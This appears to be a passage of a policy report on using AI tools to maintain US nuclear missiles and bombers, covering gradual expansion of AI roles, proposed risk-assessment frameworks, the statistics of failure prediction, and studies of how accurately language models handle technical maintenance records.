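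### From harmless tasks to graver ones

Once an organisation trusts an AI tool with harmless work, it may gradually give the tool more serious work. Nobody seems to have made this full argument for nuclear maintenance, but writers on the NC3 network have described parts of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo by a policy fellow, notes that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, which may spread to decision-support tools and other subsystems "as confidence and capability grow". Sylvia Mishra, deputy director of nuclear policy at the Institute for Security and Technology, warned in the institute's *Q&A* (2025) that states were adding AI to NC3 piecemeal and without common standards.

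Maintenance staff might first use an AI tool to find repair records, then to rank the components most in need of attention, and later to draft work orders. Eventually, its estimates might enter the count of missiles that commanders regard as ready. At each step, the office can point out that the tool has performed well, but it did so on an easier task, and success in finding repair records is poor evidence that the tool can judge the condition of a missile.

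The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which AI Now cites as a case of eroded safety practice, gives the argument some historical support. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that engineers and managers had seen damage to the booster rockets' rubber seals after earlier flights, and gradually came to treat it as acceptable because those shuttles had returned safely. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

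People's role can also change without any formal decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, automation bias can turn a person who makes the final decision into one who only watches the machine make it. A maintenance supervisor who approves 200 AI-drafted work orders a day is in that position, even if the job description gives the supervisor the final decision.

Still, using AI for one task does not force its use for the next, and the United States has rules on AI in nuclear launch decisions. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Hays observes that the country has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. But these rules largely leave earlier steps uncovered. For example,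 they do not establish who must approve the change when a tool that searches records starts ranking parts. Requiring a new review whenever a tool gets a new task, a new group of users or a new connection would address this gradual extension more directly than a ban on AI launch decisions.

### Prolonging the land-based missiles

Some analysts, including former Secretary of Defense William Perry and Tom Collina in *The Button* (2020), want the United States to retire its land-based missiles. Silos do not move, so an adversary knows where to aim. During an apparent attack, a President might feel pressed to fire the missiles before they were destroyed, because of a warning that could be false. The warning time for an intercontinental attack may be as short as 15 to 30 minutes, according to Hays, and nobody can disable the missiles once they are in flight. Bombers can turn back, and submarines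 are hard enough to find that they could retaliate later. In July 2024, more than 700 scientists signed a letter organised by the Union of Concerned Scientists that called for cancelling Sentinel, the replacement missile, and ending the land-based force.

Defenders of the missiles reply that an attacker would have to strike hundreds of hardened silos deep inside the country, which would use up many warheads and leave no doubt about the scale of the attack. They also see the missiles as insurance in case somebody finds a way to track the submarines.

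For anyone who wants the missiles gone, software that makes upkeep cheaper has a drawback even when it works perfectly, because it eases the pressure to decide whether the missiles should exist. Opponents of Sentinel are divided on this point. Matt Korda of FAS argued in *Siloed Thinking* (2021) that the government should seriously consider extending the life of Minuteman III instead of building a new missile, and a good maintenance tool would help that plan. None of the critics cited here was writing about maintenance software.

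The effect is probably small in either case. The supply-chain platform for the missile programme costs a tiny fraction of Sentinel's estimated cost. The size of the force is a political decision, and Congress has repeatedly barred the Air Force from going below 400 missiles.

People who want the missiles retired also have reason to care about their condition in the meantime. In September 1980 a technician working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell down the silo and pierced a fuel tank. The missile exploded the next morning, killing one airman and throwing the warhead clear of the silo, though there was no nuclear detonation. Minuteman III burns solid fuel in its main stages, so the accident could not recur in the same form, but bad maintenance on any nuclear missile is dangerous. Better information would not have prevented this accident. According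 to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), the instructions called for a torque wrench, but the crew had left it behind and used a ratchet instead.

The Damascus accident supports using AI to keep missiles safe more clearly than using it to keep more of them on alert. Someone who favours retiring the missiles could accept the first use and oppose the second, though the same database might well serve both. A shrinking force would also need good records, since crews would have to remove and store the missiles. Retiring missiles would also ease the shortage of parts, because each one could supply spares for the rest.

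### Use under conditions

Some analysts who share the doubts about reliability do not want a general ban. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026) describes generative and agentic AI as highly unsuitable for weapons systems, but recommends rigorous governance and testing rather than prohibition. It covers weapons but not their maintenance. The proposals from FAS authors apply more directly to support work, because they grade uses by the harm a mistake could cause.

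Hays divides AI in NC3 into three levels of risk. Launching a strike without human authorisation is high risk. Sorting information in a command centre is medium risk, because it may bias what leaders see. Predictive maintenance and logistics scheduling for antennas and hardened communications equipment are low risk, with little direct strategic effect. He also rates routine monitoring of the status of nuclear forces as low risk. That rating is more debatable, because he suggests that AI could also help leaders work out which forces had survived an attack, and the same kind of status data would then inform a much more serious decision.

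The FAS memo proposes a written framework for assessing risk. Five bodies would draft it together:

- the Pentagon office responsible for nuclear deterrence policy and programmes
- the Pentagon's main policy office
- Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces
- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's advanced research agency
- the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads

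Strategic Command and the Pentagon's central AI office would then apply the framework. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials settle requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal, because the council lacks AI specialists.

The assessment would have three tests. Testers would measure how often a model fabricates content, using data like those it would process in service. They would watch operators use the tool in realistic conditions, including when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also stage attacks on the system and its users. For a maintenance tool, the second test might involve giving a crew some deliberately wrong answers at the end of a long winter shift and counting how many the crew caught.

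The framework in the Federation of American Scientists memo would be stricter where a failure could directly affect escalation or deterrence. It would be less strict for models of warhead ageing, though the memo warns that a poorly protected model could leak technical data about the weapons. But the framework covers only NC3 and the NNSA's care of warheads. Neither category includes the Air Force's upkeep of missiles, except perhaps where its records concern launch control centres. The framework would therefore need to be extended to cover the tool that the Air Force asked about in July.

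Hays proposes a National NC3 AI Certification Authority with legal power. It would draw experts from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, federally funded research centres and civilian life. It would set minimum standards for performance, robustness, explainability, cybersecurity and governance, and oversee independent tests and a phased introduction. Developers would need fresh certification whenever the model or its surroundings changed materially, which fairly directly addresses the worry about gradual extension.

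The authority would cover any AI system meant for NC3, and Hays does not describe a lighter procedure for uses he rates as low risk. A program that schedules antenna repairs could face the same process as one that interprets radar warnings. The FAS memo's graded approach would avoid that if assessors graded each use by the consequences of a wrong answer. The same tool might both locate a part in a warehouse and confirm that it is the right part for a safety device, and those two uses deserve different treatment.

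Hays adds several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses. Some, such as international treaties and licences for large training clusters, suit far more powerful AI than a maintenance office would use. Others would work well in maintenance. Developers would test a system in isolation, and people could switch it off by a means it does not control. Qualified users could flag and correct wrong answers, somewhat as Wikipedia's editors do, with a record of every change. Maintainers are well placed to do this because they see the actual part and can report when its record is wrong.

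He also suggests running several independent AI systems and comparing their answers. Perrow and Sagan would presumably have been wary, since more systems mean more complexity. The comparison helps only when the systems make different mistakes. If three models use the same outdated drawing, they may well select the same wrong part.

All of this requires people to do the testing. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reported Khlaaf's view that such testing usually takes much longer than the timescales of four Pentagon contracts for commercial AI models. She also noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office. Neither the FAS memo nor Hays gives a budget or staffing figure for the proposed work.

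## Can AI predict failures in old missiles and bombers?

Failure prediction works best on machines that run often, carry many sensors and break often enough to leave a useful record. Jet engines meet these conditions fairly well, old bombers meet them in part, and missiles that stand in silos for decades meet them poorly. Most published successes come from helicopters, fighters and ground vehicles, so they may not fully apply to nuclear weapons.

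### From failure records to a work order

Predictions of failure are based on failure histories, sensor readings, or both. A failure history gives the age at which each part of a certain type broke and the ages of those still working. A sensor reading, such as the vibration of a gearbox, describes the condition of one part. Older aircraft have few sensors, so the Air Force supplements their readings with historical data, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a review of predictive maintenance in the American armed services.

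An engineer then fits a model of how the risk of failure changes with age. The Weibull model described earlier can also give the hazard, which is the rate of failure at age *t* among parts that have lasted that long:

h(*t*) = (k/λ)(*t*/λ)^(k−1)

Here k and λ are the β and η of the earlier formula. The value of k largely determines whether it makes sense to replace an old part. If k is below 1, the hazard falls with age, so replacing an old part that still works raises the risk of failure. If k equals 1, the hazard stays at 1/λ and replacement gains nothing. Replacing a part before it fails can be worthwhile only if k is above 1.

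The invented capacitor from the first section, with k = 3 and λ = 80 years, has a hazard of about 0.06 percent a year at age 10, 1.5 percent at age 50, and 3.75 percent at age 80.

Next, someone has to choose a threshold, the level of risk at which crews should act. If the rule is to inspect any capacitor with a 5 percent chance of failing within two years, this type reaches the threshold at about age 65. The model cannot determine the right threshold, because that depends on how serious a failure would be and how much work an inspection takes. With a lower threshold, crews catch more faults but also inspect more parts that are sound.

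The last step is a work order to inspect, test or replace the part. The crew's findings should be added to the data, but this is easy to neglect. If a crew replaces a part that still works and nobody tests the old one, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. A successful programme also prevents failures that engineers would need to study to improve the model. Military supply rules were another obstacle, since a unit normally has to hand in a broken part to get a new one. GAO found that the Air Force and Navy arranged exceptions for their trials so that units could hand in parts that had not yet broken. If the repair depots tested those parts and recorded the results, engineers would have valuable evidence of whether the forecasts were right.

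Machine learning replaces only the formula. Engineers still need a sensible threshold and an honest record of the outcome.

### How often an alarm is right

A detector with impressive accuracy figures can still raise mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 4 missiles in a force of 400 are faulty, and a detector catches 90 percent of faulty missiles but also wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. On average, it will flag 3.6 of the 4 faulty missiles and 19.8 of the 396 sound ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms will be real.

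The table shows what happens when one feature of the example changes at a time.

| Case | Real faults | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 3.6 | 19.8 | 15% |
| Detector catches 99% of faults | 4 | 4.0 | 19.8 | 17% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.5% | 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Ten times as many faults | 40 | 36 | 18 | 67% |

Catching nearly every fault barely improves the share of alarms that are real, because sound missiles outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1 and almost all the errors come from them. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its original value raises that share much more. The last row shows that an alarm from the same detector is more likely to be real when faults are more common, so alarms are least trustworthy in a force that is in good condition.

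A buyer should therefore ask any seller for the false alarm rate and the number of faults expected in the fleet, since a claim of "90 percent accuracy" includes neither. GAO mentions an airline that claims more than 95 percent of its maintenance prompts are valid. To match that in the invented missile force, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,100 sound missiles. To be reasonably sure the rate was that low, testers would need over 6,000 independent checks of sound missiles without a single false alarm.

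A second check can help a great deal if it relies on different evidence. Suppose crews in the original example follow each alarm with another test that has the same error rates as the detector but makes unrelated mistakes. About 3.2 real faults and one false alarm would remain, so roughly 77 percent of the confirmed alarms would be real. But the two tests together would miss about 0.8 of the 4 faults, compared with 0.4 for the detector alone. If both tests read the same worn sensor, however, the second will mostly repeat the mistakes of the first.

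### Why missiles are harder than aircraft

An aircraft engine produces new readings under load on every flight, and crews can open it afterwards to check whether a warning was right. Researchers also have plenty of examples to practise on. NASA simulated jet engines running until they failed, producing one of the most widely used data sets in academic work on failure prediction. Its simplest part contains 100 complete engine histories for training, with 21 sensor readings for every flight.

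A missile's main rocket motors offer nothing similar, because they burn only once. The propellant ages chemically while it sits in the silo, and engineers learn about its condition mainly by inspecting motors and by cutting up or firing samples. Flight tests provide further evidence, but each one uses up a missile.

Still, a missile on alert is only partly dormant. Its guidance gyroscopes keep spinning, and the electronics on the ground run day and night. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led Air Force Global Strike Command in the mid-2010s, complained that people saw the ICBM as a "no-fly system" rather than an "always-fly system", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He added that the Air Force could no longer "fly to fail on every item", meaning wait for each one to break, as it had in the past.

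Prediction is therefore more likely to work for some parts of the system than for others. If each of 400 silos has one copy of a component that runs continuously, and 1.5 percent of the copies fail each year, engineers get about six failures a year to study. They would get only about four in a decade from a component that sits idle and fails at 0.1 percent a year. The diodes, resistors and capacitors that officials told GAO they were unsure about are probably closer to the first case, since much of that equipment is always on. A good model of these parts would be useful, provided someone has recorded the failures consistently.

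A shortage of recorded failures matters most when a forecast extends beyond the ages anyone has observed. In another invented example, two engineers study the same type of part, and both estimate that 22 percent of the parts fail by age 50. One fits a curve with k = 3 and λ = 80 years, and the other uses k = 5 and λ = 66 years. With only a handful of recorded failures, they often cannot tell from the data which curve is better. Under the first curve, 47 percent of the parts still working at age 50 survive to age 80, compared with about 10 percent under the second. The first engineer would buy some spares, while the second would start looking for a replacement design.

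This gap is plausible for Minuteman III. TechRadar's *US Air Force wants AI help to keep its Minuteman III nukes* pointed out that the oldest missiles could approach 80 years of service if the force lasts until 2050. But few missiles are that old in every part, because the Air Force put new propellant into the motors and replaced much of the guidance electronics in programmes that ran into the 2000s. Failures from before a redesign may also be of little use in predicting how the part now in the silo will fail. Failure histories are spread over some 60 unconnected systems, which makes it even harder to establish which version of a part failed and at what age.

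Officials told GAO that the missile has performed well, which also makes failures harder to predict because modellers have few past failures to work with. Kyle Balzer, a scholar of nuclear strategy, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the components would eventually degrade however good the maintainers were. Prediction could help the Air Force decide which parts to replace first, but it would not remove the need to replace them.

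### What the armed services have achieved

GAO's 2022 review is still the fullest public account of how well the military predicts equipment failures. From November 2021 to December 2022, its auditors sent written questions to the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, examined plans and budgets, and visited or spoke with units trying predictive maintenance, including a B-1 bomber wing in Texas. With the services' help, they chose units that seemed most relevant or had made the most progress, so the sample probably made the practice look more advanced than it was.

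The review covered ground vehicles, ships and aircraft but not missiles. It also left out submarines because officials had not identified any predictive maintenance on them. A Navy instruction from January 2022 requires predictive maintenance on ships and submarines where it is feasible and worth the cost, but permits exclusions for nuclear propulsion and ballistic missile systems.

The services reported the following results to GAO, among others.

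| Service | Equipment | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Army | UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million in avoided costs over six years |
| Marine Corps | Amphibious assault vehicles | 32% less downtime after 18 months |
| Navy and Marine Corps | H-1 helicopters | About 29 emergency landings avoided |
| Navy | F/A-18 and EA-18G jets | About 80% fewer in-flight episodes of oxygen or pressure trouble among aircrew |
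| Air Force | Eight C-5 cargo aircraft | 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance avoided in under two years |
| Air Force | Ten B-1 bombers | $5 million saved in two years |

The most convincing of these cases involve parts that someone could examine. On the H-1 helicopters, crews removed bearings that were cracked or contaminated, which confirms that the warnings reflected real problems. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a malfunction in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. An Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives and the aircraft. These cases are good evidence that prediction can work on rotating machinery that engineers understand well.

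The savings are less certain because they depend on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The Air Force valued its 84 hours on the C-5 at $1.2 million, or more than $14,000 an hour, so most of the figure must come from something other than labour, such as parts or lost flying time. The fall in oxygen and pressure trouble may not be entirely due to the Navy's predictive programme, which began in 2019. Reported episodes had climbed from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017, and numbers that have risen so sharply often fall partly on their own, or because several people try to fix the problem at once.

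A fairer test would use predictions to guide maintenance on some aircraft chosen at random, keep similar aircraft on the usual schedule, and compare the two groups. None of the results GAO listed included such a comparison. Army aviation officials acknowledged that they had neither a specific measure nor enough historical data to show cause and effect.

GAO also reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the services did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. In 2002, the Pentagon had first told the services to pursue predictive maintenance. Twenty years later, they had sensors, software and trial projects, but the forecasts seldom changed what maintainers did.

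Mistrust was one reason. When the Navy first tried predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. For a second trial aboard the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. Because the Navy made both changes at once, it is unclear from the trial which mattered more. The crew's first reaction was reasonable, since sailors who keep finding nothing wrong will stop looking. In the invented missile force, about 85 percent of alarms would be false.

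Predictive maintenance also depends on having enough spare parts. The Air Force chose components of the KC-135 tanker for prediction partly because it had enough spares for them, but after three years of predictive maintenance it had no replacements left. Crews who replace a part before it fails need the new one sooner, and a repair depot may not yet have an old one to refurbish. The Minuteman III missile could run out of spares more quickly, since some of its parts have no manufacturer.

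Saving maintenance hours can justify cutting maintainers' posts, because the services calculate how many people they need from the hours that maintenance takes. An Army transportation company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year, and the Army had to exempt it from staff reductions so that its people could work through other jobs. A missile wing facing the changeover to Sentinel would presumably need similar protection.

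### Unfinished measurement

As of GAO's latest updates, in January 2026, the services had carried out nine of its 16 recommendations. The Air Force put its Rapid Sustainment Office in charge of predictive maintenance in April 2023 and revised its plan the following month. The seven recommendations still open mostly concern measurement. The Air Force had expected to finish a plan with specific measures and goals by December 2025 but had not shown that it had one. It also had yet to give GAO its procedures for monitoring and reporting results, which were due by June 2026.

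The Navy has gone further and now tracks scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. In April 2025 it issued guidance for annual reporting. These measures are better than the goals it had when GAO visited, which concerned the mix of work. For the F/A-18, the Navy wanted unplanned repairs to fall from 40 percent of maintenance in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025, and predictive work to grow to 47 percent. Crews could have moved towards that target by replacing many parts that still worked.

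To judge a failure detector, the Air Force would also need to count how many of its alarms were real and how many failures it missed. Maintenance hours per flight hour mean little for a missile, so the missile force needs its own measures, such as days off alert for each type of fault.

### Aircraft engines and the B-52 in 2026

Air Force officials told reporters at an industry conference in Dayton, Ohio, in July 2026 that most of their efforts to use AI in maintenance were still experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*. Brigadier General William Ottati, who manages the service's transport and tanker programmes, said the Air Force had its "foot in the pool" but needed to go deeper. He also wanted to know where vendors got their data, since bad data would produce bad answers.

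Engines were the main exception. John Sneden, who runs the propulsion programmes, said his office already used reliability software built on decades of maintenance data. It covers the J85 engine of the T-38 training jet and the T56 of the C-130 transport. McDonald's *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts* also listed the F100, which powers some fighters, as already covered, while DefenseScoop wrote that the software would soon extend to it. None of the three engines powers a strategic bomber, although some F-15 fighters with the F100 can carry nuclear bombs. Neither account gave an error rate or a comparison with the previous method.

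The B-52 is the closest this work has come to the strategic nuclear force. Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who manages the bomber programmes, said in July 2026 that AI maintenance tools would enter the B-52 programme within a year. Decades of records make the aircraft a promising candidate, but Spaulding warned that turning old data into reliable advice was "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice".

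Upgrades to the B-52 will make some of those records less useful. *Air Force completes B-52 modernization milestones* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Air Force passed acquisition milestones for a new radar and new engines meant to keep the bomber viable through 2050. Once the new engines are installed, the failure history of the current ones will be of little use. But the new engine is a military version of one that powers business jets, and Sneden told McDonald that predictive tools were typically found on commercial-style engines. The new engine may therefore come with better data from civil operators than the B-52's own records could supply. The long history should still help with the old wiring, structure and hydraulics, which will stay in the aircraft.

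The Air Force is also addressing more familiar causes of delay through a readiness campaign for the B-52 and the B-1, which no longer carries nuclear weapons. The campaign aims to speed up parts deliveries and depot maintenance (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force launches B-52, B-1 readiness campaign*). If more bombers are ready to fly in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed unless the Air Force introduces the tools on some aircraft before others and keeps separate figures for each group.

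### Missed faults and needless work

The right threshold for raising an alarm depends on comparing the harm from missed faults with the harm from false alarms. A missed fault may leave a missile that looks ready but would not launch or reach its target. Launch crews monitor their missiles constantly and notice some failures at once, but others stay hidden until someone runs a particular test. A false alarm sends a maintenance crew to a sound missile, which may have to come off alert while they work on it.

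Judged only by readiness, even a mediocre detector can be worth having. Suppose that in the invented force of 400 missiles, each visit takes a missile off alert for two days, while a hidden fault would leave a missile useless for 100 days before anyone found it. Acting on an alarm then improves readiness on average whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2 percent (two days divided by 100). About 15 percent of the detector's alarms are real, well above that threshold. One round of checks leads to about 23 visits, which take up 47 missile-days of alert time but prevent the loss of about 360.

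The result reverses if the detector runs every month. Suppose four new faults appear over the year and each month's false alarms are independent of the previous month's. Crews would make about 240 needless visits, losing 480 missile-days, while finding all four faults would save at most 400. Each alarm would have about a 1.5 percent chance of being real. The Air Force wants its Minuteman III data tool to refresh its information in near real time. A tool that refreshed its warnings that often would need a far lower false alarm rate than one that engineers consult once a year.

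This arithmetic leaves out accidents, which are rare but can do much more damage than a few days off alert. The Titan II explosion near Damascus, Arkansas, described earlier, began with what a Defense Department summary in *The Broken Arrow Project*, a digital history of nuclear weapons accidents, called "routine maintenance". The dropped socket fell about eighty feet, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas. The tool the crew used in place of the correct wrench had been serving as a doorstop, according to Arkansas Online's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015).

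The authorities evacuated about 1,400 people from the surrounding area. Two technicians who had gone in to investigate the leak were trying to leave at about three in the morning when the missile exploded. The explosion killed one airman and injured 21 other people. The same silo had already had a serious leak in January 1978, when a cloud of toxic oxidiser 3,000 feet long drifted across a highway and made four people ill. Minuteman III has solid-fuelled main stages, but even it uses toxic liquid propellants in the small stage that steers its warheads.

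A more recent accident involved Minuteman III itself. In January 2016 the Associated Press reported that a missile in a Colorado silo operated by F.E. Warren Air Force Base had stopped working during a diagnostic test on 16 May 2014. Three airmen came to find the fault the next day. The team leader did not follow the technical guidance correctly, and the work damaged the missile. The Air Force put the damage at $1.8 million and removed the missile from its silo. Nobody was hurt, and the Air Force did not publish its full investigation report.

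Both accidents show that work on a missile carries its own risk. A detector that sends crews to 20 sound missiles exposes those missiles, and the people working on them, to that risk. Better predictions might not have prevented either accident, since the missile in Colorado had stopped working and nothing suggests that the work at Damascus was unnecessary. The Air Force has not published how often maintenance damages a missile, so outsiders cannot quantify the risk. The service could estimate it from its own accident records and account for it when setting the detector's threshold.

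The risk also depends on what crews do after an alarm. Reading a voltage remotely is much safer than opening a silo and removing a part. If a fault is unlikely to become urgent, crews may do best to repeat the reading, compare it with a separate measurement, and add the part to the list for the next planned visit. A forecast used this way can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm. Replacing parts based on the forecast alone would require much better evidence, particularly for parts with no spares.

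## Can AI make scattered technical records reliable?

Most of the work of joining the Minuteman III records would happen before a language model writes anything. Software has to collect the records, work out which ones describe the same part, and find the ones relevant to a question. An error at any of these stages can produce a wrong answer that is well written and cites a real source. In published tests, language models have been fairly good at finding a page in a single manual and at filling gaps in a log, but poor at deciding whether two identifiers refer to the same object.

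### From sixty systems to one answer

The Air Force has not published a design for the tool it asked about in July 2026, but most such tools work in much the same way. In an invented example, an engineer at a wing with 150 silos asks which of them hold a certain capacitor past its rated life. Ninety silos have the original capacitor, which has a rated life of 20 years, and in 30 of those it is between 21 and 30 years old. The other 60 silos have a successor with a rated life of 35 years, which crews installed 25 years ago. The correct answer is a list of 30 silos.

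The software first copies the records or builds an index that points to them. It must read scanned drawings as well as database tables, and a smudged digit can make it mistake one part number for another. It may also find several versions of the same drawing, because people keep copies on their own drives. Suppose the maker rated a capacitor for 25 years and engineers later cut that to 20. The archive may contain both figures, and the superseded drawing may have the more recent file date because somebody opened and saved it last year. An organisation can settle such conflicts in advance by naming a system of record, the database whose entries count as official when records disagree. Someone with authority still has to choose that database, even if all the records have been copied into one place.

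Next, the software matches records that describe the same part under different names or numbers. A repair log may give no number and only mention a "filter cap". *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in civil aviation, where one manufacturer calls a part a "washer" and another calls it a "spacer".

A standard method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, compares two records field by field. For each field, an analyst estimates how often the entries agree when the records describe the same part, and how often they agree when the records describe different parts. Dividing the first figure by the second shows how strongly agreement in that field suggests a match. The invented figures below are for the two capacitors, whose records agree on all three fields.

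| Field | Agrees if same part | Agrees if different parts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Capacitance | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| Voltage | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |

If the fields are independent, the software can multiply the ratios, which gives about 1,600. If one in every 100 pairs it compares really is the same part, the odds before the comparison are 99 to 1 against a match. Multiplying by 1,600 turns them into about 16 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 94 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, the software wrongly links the two capacitors. Their rated lives, 20 and 35 years, could have prevented this, but the repair log in this example has no field for rated life. If it did, and a difference in that field were seven times as common between different parts as between records of the same part, the probability would fall to 70 percent and the software could pass the pair to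 a person.

The assumption of independence also fails for replacement parts, where it matters most. Engineers design a replacement to have the same voltage, capacitance and fit as the original, so the records for an obsolete part and its successor tend to match on many fields at once. A language model can also compare written descriptions, but those will be similar too.

The software then looks for relevant records. For text, it usually converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the few passages closest to the question. This works when the answer is on one page. To list 30 silos, however, an AI agent would have to write a query that goes through every installation record, because a few passages would not cover them all. If a crew replaced a capacitor in 2015 without logging it, the query will use the old capacitor's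 installation date. A silo with no record will be missing from the list.

Finally, the language model writes the answer. It may invent a detail, such as an installation date for a silo whose entry is blank. Even if it reports the query's result accurately, the answer is still wrong, because the wrong match makes the software apply one rated life to all 150 silos. If the software uses 35 years, it finds no capacitor too old, so the engineer reads that no silo needs attention and all 30 overdue parts stay in place. If it uses 20 years, it lists 90 silos, including 60 whose capacitors are not overdue.

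Each of those 90 lines could correctly cite a work order with the right installation date. The mistake is in the link between two part numbers, and that link isn't in any work order. The engineer would find the mistake only by noticing the different part number and realising what it meant. A safer design would show the part number from the record beside the one in the question, with the name of whoever approved the link.

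A spot check of ten lines from the list of 90 would almost certainly include several wrong ones, so an engineer who knew the parts would have a good chance of catching the problem. An empty list leaves nothing to check. Scattered errors are also hard to catch. If each line of a 150-line list has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the whole list will be correct only about 22 percent of the time. Yet a check of ten lines will find no errors about 90 percent of the time.

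### How accurate language models are on technical records

Ha and colleagues built a search tool for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. A language model wrote 400 test questions, and two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians reviewed them. The tool ranked the right page first 69 percent of the time and put it among the first five 93 percent of the time. On questions about specifications, such as torque limits, the right page was always among the first five. On questions about diagrams, it was first only 47 percent of the time and among the first five 84 percent of the time. That is a drawback for missile maintainers, who rely heavily on drawings.

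These figures describe the search, not the written answers. The researchers scored 100 of the answers by how close each came in meaning to a reference answer. The average score was 87 percent, which is not the share of answers that were correct. A completely correct reply about a torque range, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, also scored 87 percent, and a reply with the wrong numbers might have scored nearly as well.

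In one failure in the Cessna test, the tool was asked how to remove a radio antenna. Its search missed the page with the procedure but found the next page, which has only a diagram. The language model wrote a five-step procedure from the diagram and cited the figure by number. It left out the manual's first step, turning off the master switch, and said to disconnect the cable before removing the screws, the reverse of the manual's order.

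Working without such a tool is often no better. Earlier research cited by Ha and colleagues found that aircraft technicians spend 20 to 40 percent of their time looking for information, and that some begin work without reading the manual because the right page is hard to find. The tool answered each question in about 17 seconds for less than one cent. The researchers did not compare it with technicians doing their own searches, so it is unclear which makes fewer errors.

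*Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the matching problem. It tested six language models on artificial vehicle maintenance logs with planted faults. The models worked as agents that could query a vehicle register, odometer readings and a list of permitted repair terms, and they had to accept each record, reject it or correct one field. Each log had 210 records, divided equally among sound records and six kinds of faulty ones. The table gives results for GPT-5, the strongest model on most of these tasks.

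| Condition of the record | Handled correctly by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Sound | 99.3% |
| Missing value | 100% |
| Misspelt or invalid value | 83.7% |
| Wrong kind of vehicle identifier | 27.7% |
| Wrong end date | 0% |

The identifier fault resembles the capacitor problem. A record might have a vehicle's serial number where its licence plate should be. The register listed both side by side, so an ordinary database look-up could have corrected the error. GPT-5 corrected little more than a quarter of these errors, and no other model corrected more than a tenth. None of the six models corrected any of the wrong end dates, which required an agent to notice from the odometer that the vehicle was back on the road before its repair had supposedly ended.

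Even an error rate of 0.7 percent on sound records could mean 700 good records wrongly changed or rejected in an archive that holds 100,000 of them. Similarly, false alarms outnumber real ones in a healthy missile force because even a small error rate produces many errors when most of the items checked are sound. The risk to good records is a strong argument for letting an agent read the records but not alter them.

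*Plant Memory* (2026) compares a language model with hand-written rules on 399 artificial work orders from an industrial plant. The rules identified how a part had failed in 88.9 percent of the orders and the model in 55.4 percent. The model often took the label "preventive" literally and classed real wear failures as planned work. When the researchers let it override the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the data, and a diagnostic tool that used the data answered 21 of 28 questions correctly instead of 23. A similar loss in the missile programme would make parts look more durable than they are, and any forecast of their failures would have the same error. When the researchers merged the two sets of results differently, the model raised accuracy in identifying what the maintainers had done from 93 to 95 percent without making the diagnoses worse.

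All three studies used artificial questions or records and tested language models from 2025. Newer models are better at using tools and may well handle identifiers better. But real records are messier, and *Plant Memory* warns that unfamiliar abbreviations and local idioms would lower accuracy. The rules might also lose their lead on text that the people who wrote them had never seen. The Air Force could test this on its own records. Part of the test could follow *CAMB* (2025), a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance that scores language models on whether they match a fault description to the right manual entry.

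### Whether people catch the mistakes

An engineer would normally check the tool's answer before it affected work at the silo. How well that check protects against errors depends on how much automation bias weakens it. In one of the clearest experiments, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced. A records tool that works well for its first few months could create the same kind of trust.

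Military users may be more sceptical of AI advice than civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from three visible features, then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed it to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was correct; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of trials, but this seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

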